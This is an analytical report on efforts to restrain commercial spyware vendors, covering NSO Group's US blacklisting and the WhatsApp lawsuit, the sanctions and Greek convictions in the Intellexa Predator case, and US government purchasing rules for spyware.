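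The money bought NSO very little access. During the Biden administration, the company tried and failed to meet the national security adviser, and sought to have its listing discussed when President Biden met Israel's prime minister in July 2022. In November 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, it asked for an urgent meeting with the secretary of state and presented Pegasus as a weapon against terrorism. A meeting with Trump's National Security Council staff was scheduled for May 2025, but the staff cancelled it when they learned that NSO's underlying goal was removal from the list. An official told The Washington Post that the White House had no plans to seek removal.

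NSO's defense has some substance. Its software reportedly helped Mexico capture the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and helped European police break up a child abuse ring. People apparently close to the company say that the listing was "entirely political" and that the Biden administration never explained it. The Commerce Department did give its reasons in 2021, but it did not release its evidence, so NSO could not see which incidents it had to answer for.

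### Candiru

The United States listed Candiru on the same day as NSO Group, for the same reasons and on the same terms. Candiru's entry was more thorough than NSO's, giving seven other names for the company, including Saito Tech, Grindavik Solutions and Taveta, to help exporters recognise it.

Capito and colleagues cite research that linked Candiru's spyware to at least 100 victims, but the firm never became as notorious as NSO. Candiru faced the same American restrictions and the same shorter Israeli list of buyers, yet in early 2025 it still attracted an investment from the American firm Integrity Partners. This suggests that debt and bad publicity, not just the listing, did much of the damage to NSO. The comparison is weak, though, because far less is public about Candiru's finances, and a low price may have helped attract the investor.

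Both vendors eventually received American money despite being listed, so the prediction that listing might deter investors came true only for a time.

### What removal would require

NSO was almost certainly still on the Entity List in early December 2026, as no report of its removal had appeared by then. In May, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (2026), published by Lee's office, described NSO as "long blacklisted" and asked the department about the company's American owners. In June, Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that the government had not updated the list since the previous October, the longest gap in over a decade. Updates had resumed by late November, when International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026) reported the addition of seven Southeast Asian companies.

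According to DAWN, a campaign group that opposes NSO's removal from the list, the company or someone acting for it must file a request, normally with evidence that it has stopped the conduct that led to the listing and taken steps to prevent a repeat. NSO must also convince the departments that it no longer poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. Removal requires a unanimous vote, whereas a majority was enough to add the company.

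The evidence suggests that NSO would struggle to show that the abuses have stopped. It says that it does not know whom its clients target and that it ends contracts when it learns of abuses. If so, it cannot easily rule out further abuses, and researchers continue to find them. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that Pegasus was used in 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. The attack required no click or other action from him. A month before that report, a Serbian digital rights group said that 14 people, including a member of parliament, were targets of Pegasus and another spyware program (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

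Political pressure is an easier route off the list, and Israel has pressed for NSO's removal before. Matthew Borman, who handled export control policy at the Commerce Department for more than 20 years, told The Washington Post that if the Trump administration wanted to accommodate Israel, all four departments would presumably agree. The heads of those departments all answer to the president, so the unanimity rule protects the listing much better when a single agency wants NSO removed than when the White House does.

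Panagiotopoulos suggests that NSO might also make the listing ineffective by adopting an American corporate structure, because the list covers only foreign companies. This would probably only partly work, because NSO has said it will continue to operate from Israel under the defence ministry's authority. An American parent could buy servers and software freely in the US but would still need a licence to send them to the listed company in Herzliya.

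## WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group

While NSO Group was lobbying to get off the Entity List, it was losing a lawsuit in California. WhatsApp and its owner Facebook (now Meta) had filed it in October 2019, two years before the listing. Unlike the Commerce Department, WhatsApp had to prove that NSO broke the law. It succeeded, but has found the resulting court order hard to enforce.

### The attack and the claims

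In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calling feature to target about 1,400 phones. The phones were in 20 countries, according to Access Now, a digital rights group. *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) explains that NSO registered WhatsApp accounts, used them to look for weaknesses and then called the target phones from them. Each call sent malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to the phone, and the attack worked without the owner doing anything. NSO had also built a modified version of the app for this purpose (PPC Land, *WhatsApp takes NSO Group back to court for violating its spyware ban*).

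WhatsApp sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under California's equivalent. It also sued for breach of contract, because its terms of service bind anyone who opens an account. The federal act covers both people who break into a computer and people who exceed their right to use it. NSO had accounts like any other user, so its conduct fell into the second group.

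All three claims concerned what NSO had done to WhatsApp. The people whose phones NSO had targeted were not plaintiffs, which later affected the size of the award.

### NSO's claim to immunity

NSO first argued that it was immune from the lawsuit because it worked for governments. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars American courts from hearing cases against foreign states and their organs. As a private company, NSO could not use the act, so it asked for "conduct-based immunity", an older doctrine that judges developed to protect foreign officials acting in their official capacity. The argument has some logic, since it seems odd to deny immunity to a contractor who supplies a hacking tool if the foreign intelligence officer who uses it would be immune. NSO said that WhatsApp's real dispute was with the states that had bought Pegasus.

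The trial court rejected the immunity defence in July 2020. It also doubted NSO's claim that it had no role in choosing or attacking targets and only followed its customers' directions. On November 8, 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that NSO was not immune. Judge Danielle Forrest called it an "easy case" because licensing Pegasus and offering technical support did not make NSO immune, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). The court held that the act sets the immunity rules for every kind of entity, so a company outside its definition of a foreign state cannot claim immunity on any other basis.

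The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in January 2022. NSO then went to the Supreme Court, arguing that no other court had reached the same conclusion (Law Street Media, *NSO Group Continues to Fight WhatsApp Victory at Supreme Court*), but that failed too. A win for NSO could have given spyware firms an almost impenetrable shield in American courts, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in *Spyware vendors face growing backlash, legal setbacks*. Although the defence failed, it delayed any court's consideration of the hacking itself by more than two years.

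### Liability and the jury's award

The next stage was discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, writes that NSO flouted the court's discovery orders so badly that its attorneys faced sanctions. She adds that NSO tried to use discovery to extract information from WhatsApp and from outside researchers such as the Citizen Lab.

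In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on all three claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. A year later she wrote that even the limited material NSO had disclosed showed that it had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's app to design a way in for its clients. That undercut NSO's long-standing position that it only supplies the tool and its customers do the hacking.

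The jury therefore only had to set damages. On May 6, 2025, it awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation.

Hamilton cut the punitive damages on October 17, 2025. Because earlier decisions tie punitive damages to compensation, she capped them at nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports a final judgment of $4,447,190, which includes the compensation. A higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, Hamilton thought that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance for her to call NSO's conduct particularly egregious, but she added that later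 courts might.

So NSO paid less partly because its kind of wrongdoing was new to the courts. The cap also depended on WhatsApp's provable losses, which were small compared with the harm spyware can do to its targets. The whole judgment is smaller than NSO's reported lobbying bill. It is a weak deterrent unless later plaintiffs can prove larger losses or persuade a judge to allow a higher ratio.

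### The injunction

In the same ruling, Hamilton gave WhatsApp a permanent injunction, a court order with no end date. The injunction worried NSO much more than the money. Hamilton reasoned that WhatsApp sells privacy and would probably lose users if its encryption did not protect them, a harm that a one-time payment does little to repair.

Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, quotes the main terms of the court order. NSO may not develop, use or sell any technology that "interacts with or emulates any aspect of the WhatsApp Platform" without WhatsApp's written permission. It may not create WhatsApp accounts, and it may not use an intermediary to do either. It must also delete code that depends on WhatsApp and the data it took from the platform, and disable customer access.

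NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". In later filings, it called the damage "catastrophic" and potentially "existential". One reason is that the company has a single product. Pegasus made up all of its sales in 2025, according to an NSO filing quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks*.

The wording of the order is another reason. Read literally, it covers more than attacks that arrive through WhatsApp, and could include a version of Pegasus that gets into a phone some other way and then copies the WhatsApp messages stored there. A police force would pay much less for phone spyware that could not read messages in one of the world's most popular messaging apps. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab called the order a "huge competitive disadvantage" that seriously reduced the product's value. NSO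 also argued that the order threatened its future work for the US government, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*.

But NSO made these predictions while asking a judge to refuse or pause the order, so it had good reason to exaggerate. The order Hamilton signed was narrower than WhatsApp had wanted. It does not bind NSO's government customers or protect Meta's other products. NSO welcomed the exemption for customers, and its spokesman did not say directly whether even the narrower order would close the company. A year later NSO was still in business, and researchers had found Pegasus on phones hacked in 2026.

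In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed, because NSO had not shown it was likely to win. But she paused it for up to 45 days so that NSO could ask the appeals court for relief, Smalley reported in *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp*.

### The appeal

NSO's appeal, No. 25-7380 in the Ninth Circuit, challenges the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages. If NSO wins on liability, WhatsApp also loses the injunction and the damages. The two sides were still filing briefs in mid-2026, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December.

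Outside groups have supported WhatsApp in the case. The Knight Institute, a free speech litigation group at Columbia University, filed a brief in May arguing that American hacking law applies to companies that help others break into devices. Its *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) summarises the brief.

Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations filed a brief defending the injunction. They argue that journalists and activists need secure messaging. The brief also addresses national security, probably because NSO uses it to defend itself. The groups say that American agencies can already gather intelligence lawfully without NSO, that encryption protects the US government too, and that any help NSO gives Washington is incidental and unreliable.

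### The contempt ruling of October 2026

On June 8, 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for violating the injunction. It said it had investigated user reports and found attempts to trick people into opening malicious links, and it published three of the web domains involved. It also told the court that NSO had opened 23 new WhatsApp accounts, which would break the ban on creating accounts even if no phone was infected.

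The evidence came from one person, Andrew Blaich, a security investigator at Meta. He said in a written declaration that the accounts carried technical and behavioural signs that Meta had previously associated with NSO's testing. The kinds of sign he listed were account registration patterns, device information, and connections to infrastructure that Meta knew NSO controlled. He did not explain how he had found each one. WhatsApp told Hamilton that revealing its methods would make it much harder to catch spyware companies in future.

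Hamilton heard the motion in August and denied it on October 16. A party that asks for contempt must present "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than in most civil claims, where the plaintiff's account only has to be more likely true than not. According to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" when it limited the detail in its evidence. As Rijo stresses, she found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, not that NSO had obeyed the injunction. The injunction remains in effect.

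Blaich's conclusion depends on the withheld details. Without them, a court cannot tell how often unrelated accounts share the same registration patterns, or how Meta knew that a particular server belonged to NSO. Blaich may well be right, since his team has tracked NSO for years and few people know its habits better. But he works for the company that wanted NSO punished, and a judge who accepted his word alone would have to accept the same kind of evidence from any other company about its opponent.

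Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, said that making WhatsApp publish its methods would help NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals, and would lead to "complete impunity" for the spyware industry. The claim about impunity goes too far, because WhatsApp had already won its case against NSO on evidence that a court could examine. Her narrower point is strong, because an attacker who learns which signs gave it away can change them before its next attempt.

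Courts can reduce the problem, for example by sealing documents or letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see them. WhatsApp would still have to trust people working for an opponent that had already disobeyed the court's orders. Platforms use similar signs to link inauthentic accounts to influence firms, so a lawsuit against one of those firms could face the same problem.

### Apple's withdrawal and the victims' cases

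Apple ran into this conflict earlier. It sued NSO in November 2021, in what Villegas Bravo calls a nearly identical case, but asked to drop the suit in September 2024 because continuing risked exposing "vital security information". Apple could afford to continue, so money alone does not explain why WhatsApp's case reached a judgment. Apple seems to have decided that winning was not worth what it would have to disclose.

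Its withdrawal also weakened part of the reasoning against another group of plaintiffs. The Knight Institute had sued NSO in November 2022 on behalf of Carlos Dada and his colleagues at El Faro, a news outlet in El Salvador. The institute's *Dada v. NSO Group* counts 226 Pegasus infections among El Faro's employees between June 2020 and November 2021, with more attacks around the publication of major stories. The plaintiffs want NSO to name the clients responsible, and to return and then delete the data it took.

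In March 2024 Judge James Donato dismissed the journalists' case, ruling that it belonged in a court in Israel or El Salvador. The journalists had argued that California had an interest in the case because Apple, a Californian company, made the phones. Donato answered that Apple's own lawsuit already protected that interest, Courthouse News reported. Six months later Apple asked to drop its lawsuit.

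The Ninth Circuit revived the journalists' case in July 2025 in *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Ltd* (2025). The majority held that Donato had abused his discretion. Judge Bridget Bade dissented, noting that only one plaintiff was a US citizen, two more were US residents, and none of them lived in the part of California where they had sued. NSO then argued that the court lacked jurisdiction and that the US had no interest in policing what foreigners allegedly did to other foreigners' privacy, according to MLex's *NSO Group says journalists' spyware case doesn't belong in US court* (2025).

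On September 30, 2026, the district court dismissed the case again, this time because it lacked personal jurisdiction, or legal authority, over NSO. The journalists have appealed. Four years after they sued, no court has decided whether NSO broke the law by helping to hack them.

In May 2025, Villegas Bravo predicted that WhatsApp's victory would help individual victims because NSO could no longer say it was unable to defend itself in California. She was right that NSO's argument about the inconvenience of litigating there had become weaker, but the September dismissal was based on a different argument.

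Victims also have few alternatives to suing the vendor. The widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist killed in his country's consulate in Istanbul, sued NSO over spyware that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had allegedly used on her phones, but a US court dismissed her case too. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Case Brought by Jamal Khashoggi’s Widow Dismissed* notes that another judge had already dismissed a suit against the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, because heads of state are immune. Spyware vendors don't have that immunity, but they are usually based abroad.

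### What WhatsApp had that the victims lacked

WhatsApp could afford six years of litigation against a company that contested almost every step. It also had a direct claim, because NSO's attack used WhatsApp's own servers. Rijo reports that NSO's installation server sent messages through the ones in California 43 times in May 2019. Those messages gave WhatsApp an injury under hacking law and a link to the state where it sued. Someone whose phone was hacked in San Salvador has suffered more, but has a harder time showing why a California court should hear the case.

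Victims may not know they have anything to sue over. No one is required to tell them that spyware has been on their phones, and Villegas Bravo says specialists need weeks to reconstruct an infection. WhatsApp, by contrast, had its own security team and could see activity across its whole network.

Discovery also let WhatsApp's lawyers question NSO's witnesses under oath, some of whom later testified at the trial. But a court in one country has limited power over records in another, especially when the vendor's government wants them kept secret. Access Now's brief cites a 2024 Amnesty International report that Israel's government had tried to suppress revelations in the case. It also cites a January 2026 El País article about Israel blocking a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus.

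## Sanctions and criminal convictions in the Intellexa case

NSO Group was fairly easy to blacklist because one company in Herzliya made and sold Pegasus. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, is a harder target. The U.S. Department of the Treasury calls the name a marketing label for a network of companies that Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, controls wholly or partly. He exercised part of that control through Sara Hamou, his former wife and a specialist in offshore companies.

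The companies divide the work. The table lists the role the Treasury described for each one and the dates when the United States acted against it.

| Company | Country | Role | Entity List | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa S.A. | Greece | Develops software and exports it | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Intellexa Limited | Ireland | Resells technology and holds assets | July 2023 | March 2024 |
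| Cytrox AD | North Macedonia | Develops Predator | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cytrox Holdings | Hungary | Developed Predator earlier | July 2023 | March 2024 |
| Thalestris Limited | Ireland | Holds Predator's distribution rights and the group's finances | Not listed | March 2024 |
| Aliada Group | British Virgin Islands | Handled tens of millions of dollars in transactions | Not listed | September 2024 |

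A measure against one Intellexa company leaves the others free to take over its work. Predator's development had already moved once, from Hungary to North Macedonia. A government could in principle sign a contract with one company, pay a second and receive the equipment from a third.

### From the Entity List to blocking sanctions

The Commerce Department acted first, adding four of the companies to the Entity List on July 18, 2023, for trafficking in cyber exploits (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds Four Entities to Entity List for Trafficking in Cyber Exploits*, 2023). The department had recently amended its rules to confirm that protecting human rights is a ground for listing. It did not list Thalestris, which held the distribution rights.

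On March 5, 2024, the Treasury froze the American assets of Dilian, Hamou and five companies, including Thalestris. These were its first sanctions against a spyware organisation, according to Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024). On September 16, after officials concluded that the group had kept selling spyware since March, the Treasury sanctioned Aliada Group and five more people. One was Felix Bitzios, whose company had supplied Predator to a government that the Treasury did not name, according to Nextgov's *US levies more sanctions on members of global spyware vendor nexus* (2024). The others were Andrea Gambazzi, who owned Thalestris and Intellexa Limited; Merom Harpaz, a manager of Intellexa S.A.; and Panagiota Karaoli and Artemis Artemiou, whom SecurityWeek identifies as officers of companies in the group.

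The Treasury imposed the sanctions under Executive Order 13694, which covers malicious cyber activity. The provision it relied on applies to activity that uses computers and comes from outside the United States, poses a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy, and has the purpose or effect of taking money, trade secrets, personal identifiers or financial information on a large scale for commercial advantage or private gain. Spyware fits because it takes personal data and its makers profit from selling it. The provision does not require a human rights abuse, and the Treasury mentioned American victims first when it announced the sanctions. The Biden administration alleged that Predator's users had targeted more than 50 US government staff around the world.

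Foreign banks that deal with the group also risk sanctions. In theory, the rule on half-owned companies extends sanctions to companies that aren't named, but it works only when a bank or supplier can find out who owns them.

### What happened to Predator

The most detailed evidence comes from Recorded Future, a security company that tracks Predator's servers. When someone opens a Predator link, the phone contacts a server on the open internet, which relays the traffic through several others to an address in the customer's country. Researchers can use that address to infer which government is probably the customer. Recorded Future (2024) reported in September that the operators had added another layer of servers, and its researchers later judged that this was probably meant to hide the customer countries.

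Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (2025) reports that activity fell significantly after the exposures and sanctions, then resurged in early 2025. Six months later, Vögele (2025) gave an updated picture of the same company in *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web*.

| Suspected customer | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Stopped in September 2024 |
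| Angola | Went quiet around September 2024, resumed in early 2025, still active that December |
| Mozambique | Began in the first half of 2024, active until at least late June 2025 |
| Egypt, Trinidad and Tobago, Botswana | Stopped contacting Predator's central servers in March, May and June 2025 respectively |
| Kazakhstan, Mongolia, Saudi Arabia | Still in contact in December 2025 |
| Iraq | Probably still a customer in 2025 |

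These observations do not separate the effect of sanctions from that of publicity. Recorded Future links the Congolese shutdown to its own reporting, published about two weeks earlier. But the Treasury announced its second round of sanctions during those two weeks, so either or both could have caused the shutdown. A customer that stops contacting the central servers may also have moved to new ones.

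The sanctions did not shut Predator down, but researchers disagreed about whether its use had slowed. Vögele found fewer Predator servers in 2025 than in 2024 and took this as a sign that activity had slowed. Some of the fall may reflect better concealment, because the operators had begun hiding servers behind Cloudflare, a service that masks a website's real address, and had stopped using domain names that revealed the country. Google's researchers concluded that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Amnesty International reported that Google sent warnings to several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola and Egypt. Vögele counted servers and Google counted targeted accounts, and a small number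 of customers can attack many phones.

Predator attacks continued after the first sanctions. In May 2024, two months after those sanctions, an attacker used Predator to hack the phone of Teixeira Cândido, then head of Angola's journalists' union. In the summer of 2025, someone sent a Predator link over WhatsApp to a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province.

Vögele also found companies missing from the American lists. Shipping records show that PULSE FZCO, registered in a Dubai free zone, sent goods worth about $113,500 to a company in the Philippines in September 2023. In October it sent products worth about $12.4 million to a company in Kazakhstan and also shipped to Botswana's intelligence agency. Recorded Future had identified Predator customers in all three countries. If Vögele is right that PULSE FZCO was a front for Intellexa, the group was delivering through an unlisted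 company within three months of the Entity List decision.

The websites of PULSE FZCO and three related companies came online between March 8 and 26, 2024, starting three days after the Treasury's first sanctions. The timing suggests a possible link, but PULSE FZCO had already been trading for months, so the sanctions cannot explain why it existed. The sites ran on an address belonging to DreamHost, an American hosting company, which had little chance of knowing that a Dubai security consultancy might be connected to a blocked group. Sanctions raise costs, and Vögele thinks they make technology and support harder to obtain and may push staff towards personal devices and informal suppliers.

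### Three people come off the list

On December 30, 2025, the Treasury removed Hamou, Gambazzi and Harpaz from the SDN List. The Hacker News noted that the Treasury's notice gave no reason. The department then told Reuters that the decision was part of "the normal administrative process" after a petition for reconsideration, and that each had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium".

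Natalia Krapiva of Access Now argued that the public deserved to see the evidence that the three executives had left Intellexa. She said hasty removals of sanctions could signal that attacking American interests carries few consequences, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab called the decision "puzzling", according to Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026).

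The Treasury said in March 2024 that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish. That principle is reasonable, since people have less reason to leave a spyware company if leaving does not get them off the list. But nobody outside the department can check whether these three did leave. This is most serious for Gambazzi, who would presumably have to give up Thalestris and Intellexa Limited to separate himself from Intellexa. The Treasury did not say whether he had done so or who owned them. Both companies remained under sanctions in their own right, as did Dilian, Bitzios, Karaoli, Artemiou and the other four companies.

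### The Athens verdict

The criminal case began after Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, learned in March 2022 that Predator had infected his phone and that Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also wiretapped him. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, the leader of the opposition party PASOK, found that someone had targeted him with Predator too. The head of EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister lost their posts.

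On February 26, 2026, a misdemeanour court in Athens convicted Dilian, Hamou, Bitzios and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company Krikel had bought the spyware. It found that they had acted together to access information systems illegally, breach the confidentiality of communications and interfere with personal data. Some of the hacks were completed and others were only attempted. The Treasury had taken Hamou off its sanctions list just over eight weeks earlier.

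The court gave each defendant 126 years and eight months. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the sentences were this long partly because the judge accepted the prosecutor's proposal to treat the attacks as separate offences rather than one continuing offence, and counted 87 victims. Because the charges were misdemeanours, the law capped the time to serve at eight years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty*. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal.

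Even so, Scott-Railton said it was the first time an executive of a mercenary spyware company had been convicted and sentenced to prison. Dilian told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that he would appeal. In its article *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*, he calls the verdict "fundamentally irreconcilable with the evidentiary record" and objects to being made a scapegoat. As of November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an appeal.

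No official stood trial alongside them. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) recounts that the Supreme Court's prosecutors had cleared the intelligence service and political officials in July 2024, and that the Greek government has always denied buying or using Predator. Human Rights Watch objects that the prosecutors cleared them despite documented evidence of state involvement, including findings by a European Parliament inquiry. The court convicted the sellers and the owner of the firm that bought the product, but did not establish who had wanted these 87 people watched.

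That question may yet reach a court. The judge sent the trial record back to prosecutors, who are to consider whether the evidence supports espionage charges and whether Intellexa kept operating illegally in Greece in 2023 and 2024. In July 2026 Zacharias Kesses, a lawyer for the victims, said he had obtained a statement in which Dilian told an Israeli court that he had sold the software to Greek state authorities, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası*. Kesses asked the Supreme Court to reopen the archived file, according to Κοντοπούλου (2026), *Νέο αίτημα στον Άρειο Πάγο για ανάσυρση από το αρχείο της υπόθεσης*. In November he also spoke of an Intellexa vehicle inside one of EYP's most secret facilities, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). These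 claims come from one side's lawyer, though a sworn statement by the seller would be much stronger evidence than anything the public has seen.

Eight victims are also suing Intellexa S.A. and people linked to it for €1 million each (The Straits Times, *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages*, 2026). The court will hear the case on April 7, 2027 (News.gr, *Υποκλοπές*, 2026). The victims are suing where the attacks took place, unlike the Salvadoran journalists suing NSO in California, so they should have less trouble showing that the court has jurisdiction.

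### Sanctions and prosecution compared

Sanctions came sooner than convictions, but the two differed more in proof than in speed. The Entity List decision came 16 months after Koukakis's discovery and the first asset freeze two years after it, while the convictions took almost four years. The Treasury needed no judge's approval and published short descriptions of each person's role without the underlying evidence. The judge in Athens held 39 hearings and threw out the counts that the evidence did not support. He found, for instance, that 20 of the alleged attacks were only test messages.

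The American sanctions reached further than the Greek case, covering seven people and six companies across Europe and the Caribbean. Anyone who relies on banks that deal in dollars has reason to fear them. The Greek court could judge only the attacks before it, so its verdict did not directly help targets in Angola or Pakistan. Greek law also requires victims to file a formal complaint for some privacy offences, and the judge ended the prosecution in relation to 108 people who had not filed one.

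Sanctions are much easier to undo than convictions. The Treasury can lift them after a private petition, whereas only a higher court can overturn a conviction. The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou while her trial in Athens was under way, and the court later convicted her. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because the Treasury considered whether she had left Intellexa by late 2025 and the court considered what she had done several years earlier. Still, the Treasury could have waited for the verdict with little downside.

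European governments could have done more to support the American measures, since most of the listed companies were in Europe. After the September 2024 sanctions, critics attacked the European Union for not taking similar steps, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*. Sophie in 't Veld, who helped lead the European Parliament's spyware inquiry, called EU governments and institutions "the enablers in chief".

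### The case for human rights sanctions

In *Sanctions for Spyware* (2024), Mailyn Fidler, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, argues for a different legal basis, the US Magnitsky programme. It freezes the assets of people responsible for serious human rights abuses and bars them from the United States. It also covers anyone who gave an abuser material support, including technology. Officials need "credible evidence" and must consider information from non-governmental organisations, so forensic work by groups such as the Citizen Lab could serve directly as evidence.

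Fidler sets out four steps. Officials would establish that an abuse occurred, identify and probably sanction whoever committed it, link that abuser to the spyware vendor, and show that the vendor's product amounted to material support. Her example is Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician with presidential ambitions. The Citizen Lab concluded that Egypt's government had targeted him with Predator, and the authorities detained his friends and relatives. If the spyware helped with those arrests, Cytrox could qualify as having supported the abuse.

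The vendor might not need to have known. Fidler found at least seven cases in which the United States had sanctioned a supporter without describing what that person knew, including that of a man who had trained another sanctioned person's horses. Such a strict rule would give vendors a strong reason to check their customers. The programme also avoids a problem that hampered export licensing, which was how to define intrusion software, and it applies even if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and exports nothing.

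The link between spyware and abuse is hard to establish. Investigators may be able to prove that someone hacked a journalist's phone and that someone later killed the journalist, but not that the hack led to the killing. Naming the abuser also strains diplomatic relations, and in the Egyptian case it would mean accusing a partner's security agency. Fidler would avoid this by sanctioning vendors without first sanctioning their customers, which the law seems to allow but officials had not yet done.

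The Treasury had already avoided the diplomatic problem three months before Fidler's article appeared, when it froze Intellexa's assets under the cyber order without sanctioning any customer. Magnitsky sanctions would therefore add most when the victims are foreigners and the threat to the United States is hard to show. They would also be easier to copy, because the EU and at least seven countries have similar human rights laws. But as with the Intellexa sanctions, a Magnitsky listing would miss companies that nobody had connected to the group, and the Treasury could lift it without publishing its evidence.

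## Government purchasing rules and the Pall Mall Process

Licences, blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits target spyware sellers. A government can also restrict its own spyware purchases, which requires neither a judge's approval nor help from the vendor's home country. The United States did this in 2023. Its refusal to buy could hurt vendors because some badly wanted its business, and American agencies had already shown interest. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the FBI piloted Pegasus in late 2020 and the first half of 2021. By 2022, the Drug Enforcement Administration was reportedly using Graphite, made by the Israeli-founded company Paragon Solutions.

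### The test in Executive Order 14093

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) bars federal agencies from operationally using commercial spyware that poses a significant risk to the US government's security or a significant risk of misuse by foreigners. The table lists the signs agencies must look for with each risk.

| Risk | Signs of it |
|---|---|
| To the US government | A foreign government or person has used or acquired the spyware to break into the computers of the US government or its staff |
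| | The vendor keeps, passes on or uses collected data without permission, or discloses non-public information about the US government |
| | A foreign government or person that spies on the United States controls the vendor |
| Of misuse by foreigners | A foreign government or person has used the vendor's spyware on journalists, activists, politicians or similar groups to intimidate them, curb dissent or suppress civil liberties |
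| | A foreign government or person has used it to track an American without proper legal safeguards |
| | The vendor supplies governments that the State Department's annual human rights reports credibly link to systematic political repression |

The test for misuse covers everything a vendor sells. If one government has used a company's spyware to silence journalists, the company cannot pass by offering the US government a different product. The order also counts anyone who resells, brokers or rebrands spyware as supplying it, so buying through an intermediary does not avoid the test.

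An agency that approves a product must get one of six senior officials to certify the decision. They are the attorney general, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Only the attorney general may delegate the task, and only to the deputy attorney general. The agency must then notify the president's national security adviser and wait seven days before using the product, unless the adviser clears it sooner. The same six officials can waive a ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances if there is no feasible alternative.

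The order leaves large gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the order does not cover spyware the government makes itself or mention purchases by state and local agencies. The order also applies only to remote access, so it does not cover tools that extract data from phones the police have already seized. Its biggest weakness is that the agency that wants a product also judges whether the product is too risky, with the help of a classified assessment that outsiders cannot check.

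### The reward for restraint

The order also gives vendors a reason to behave better, since giving up a repressive customer improves a vendor's chances of selling to US agencies. An agency must consider whether a vendor has reduced its risks, for example by cancelling a dangerous contract, taking verifiable steps to stop continuing misuse or helping the US government to counter it. HSToday's *Biden Signs Executive Order to Prohibit U.S. Government Use of Commercial Spyware* called these "concrete remedial steps". CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies From Using Commercial Spyware* (2023) explains that the order covers American as well as foreign spyware, so vendors gain nothing by moving to the United States.

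The offer is attractive only if American contracts can replace the ones a vendor gives up. The only publicly known contract between US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and a spyware vendor was worth $2 million, less than a quarter of what Intellexa asked for one Predator system. American approval would probably be worth more to a vendor as a recommendation to other buyers. But CircleID noted that the government would not necessarily publish its list of banned products, so a vendor might have no public proof that it had reformed.

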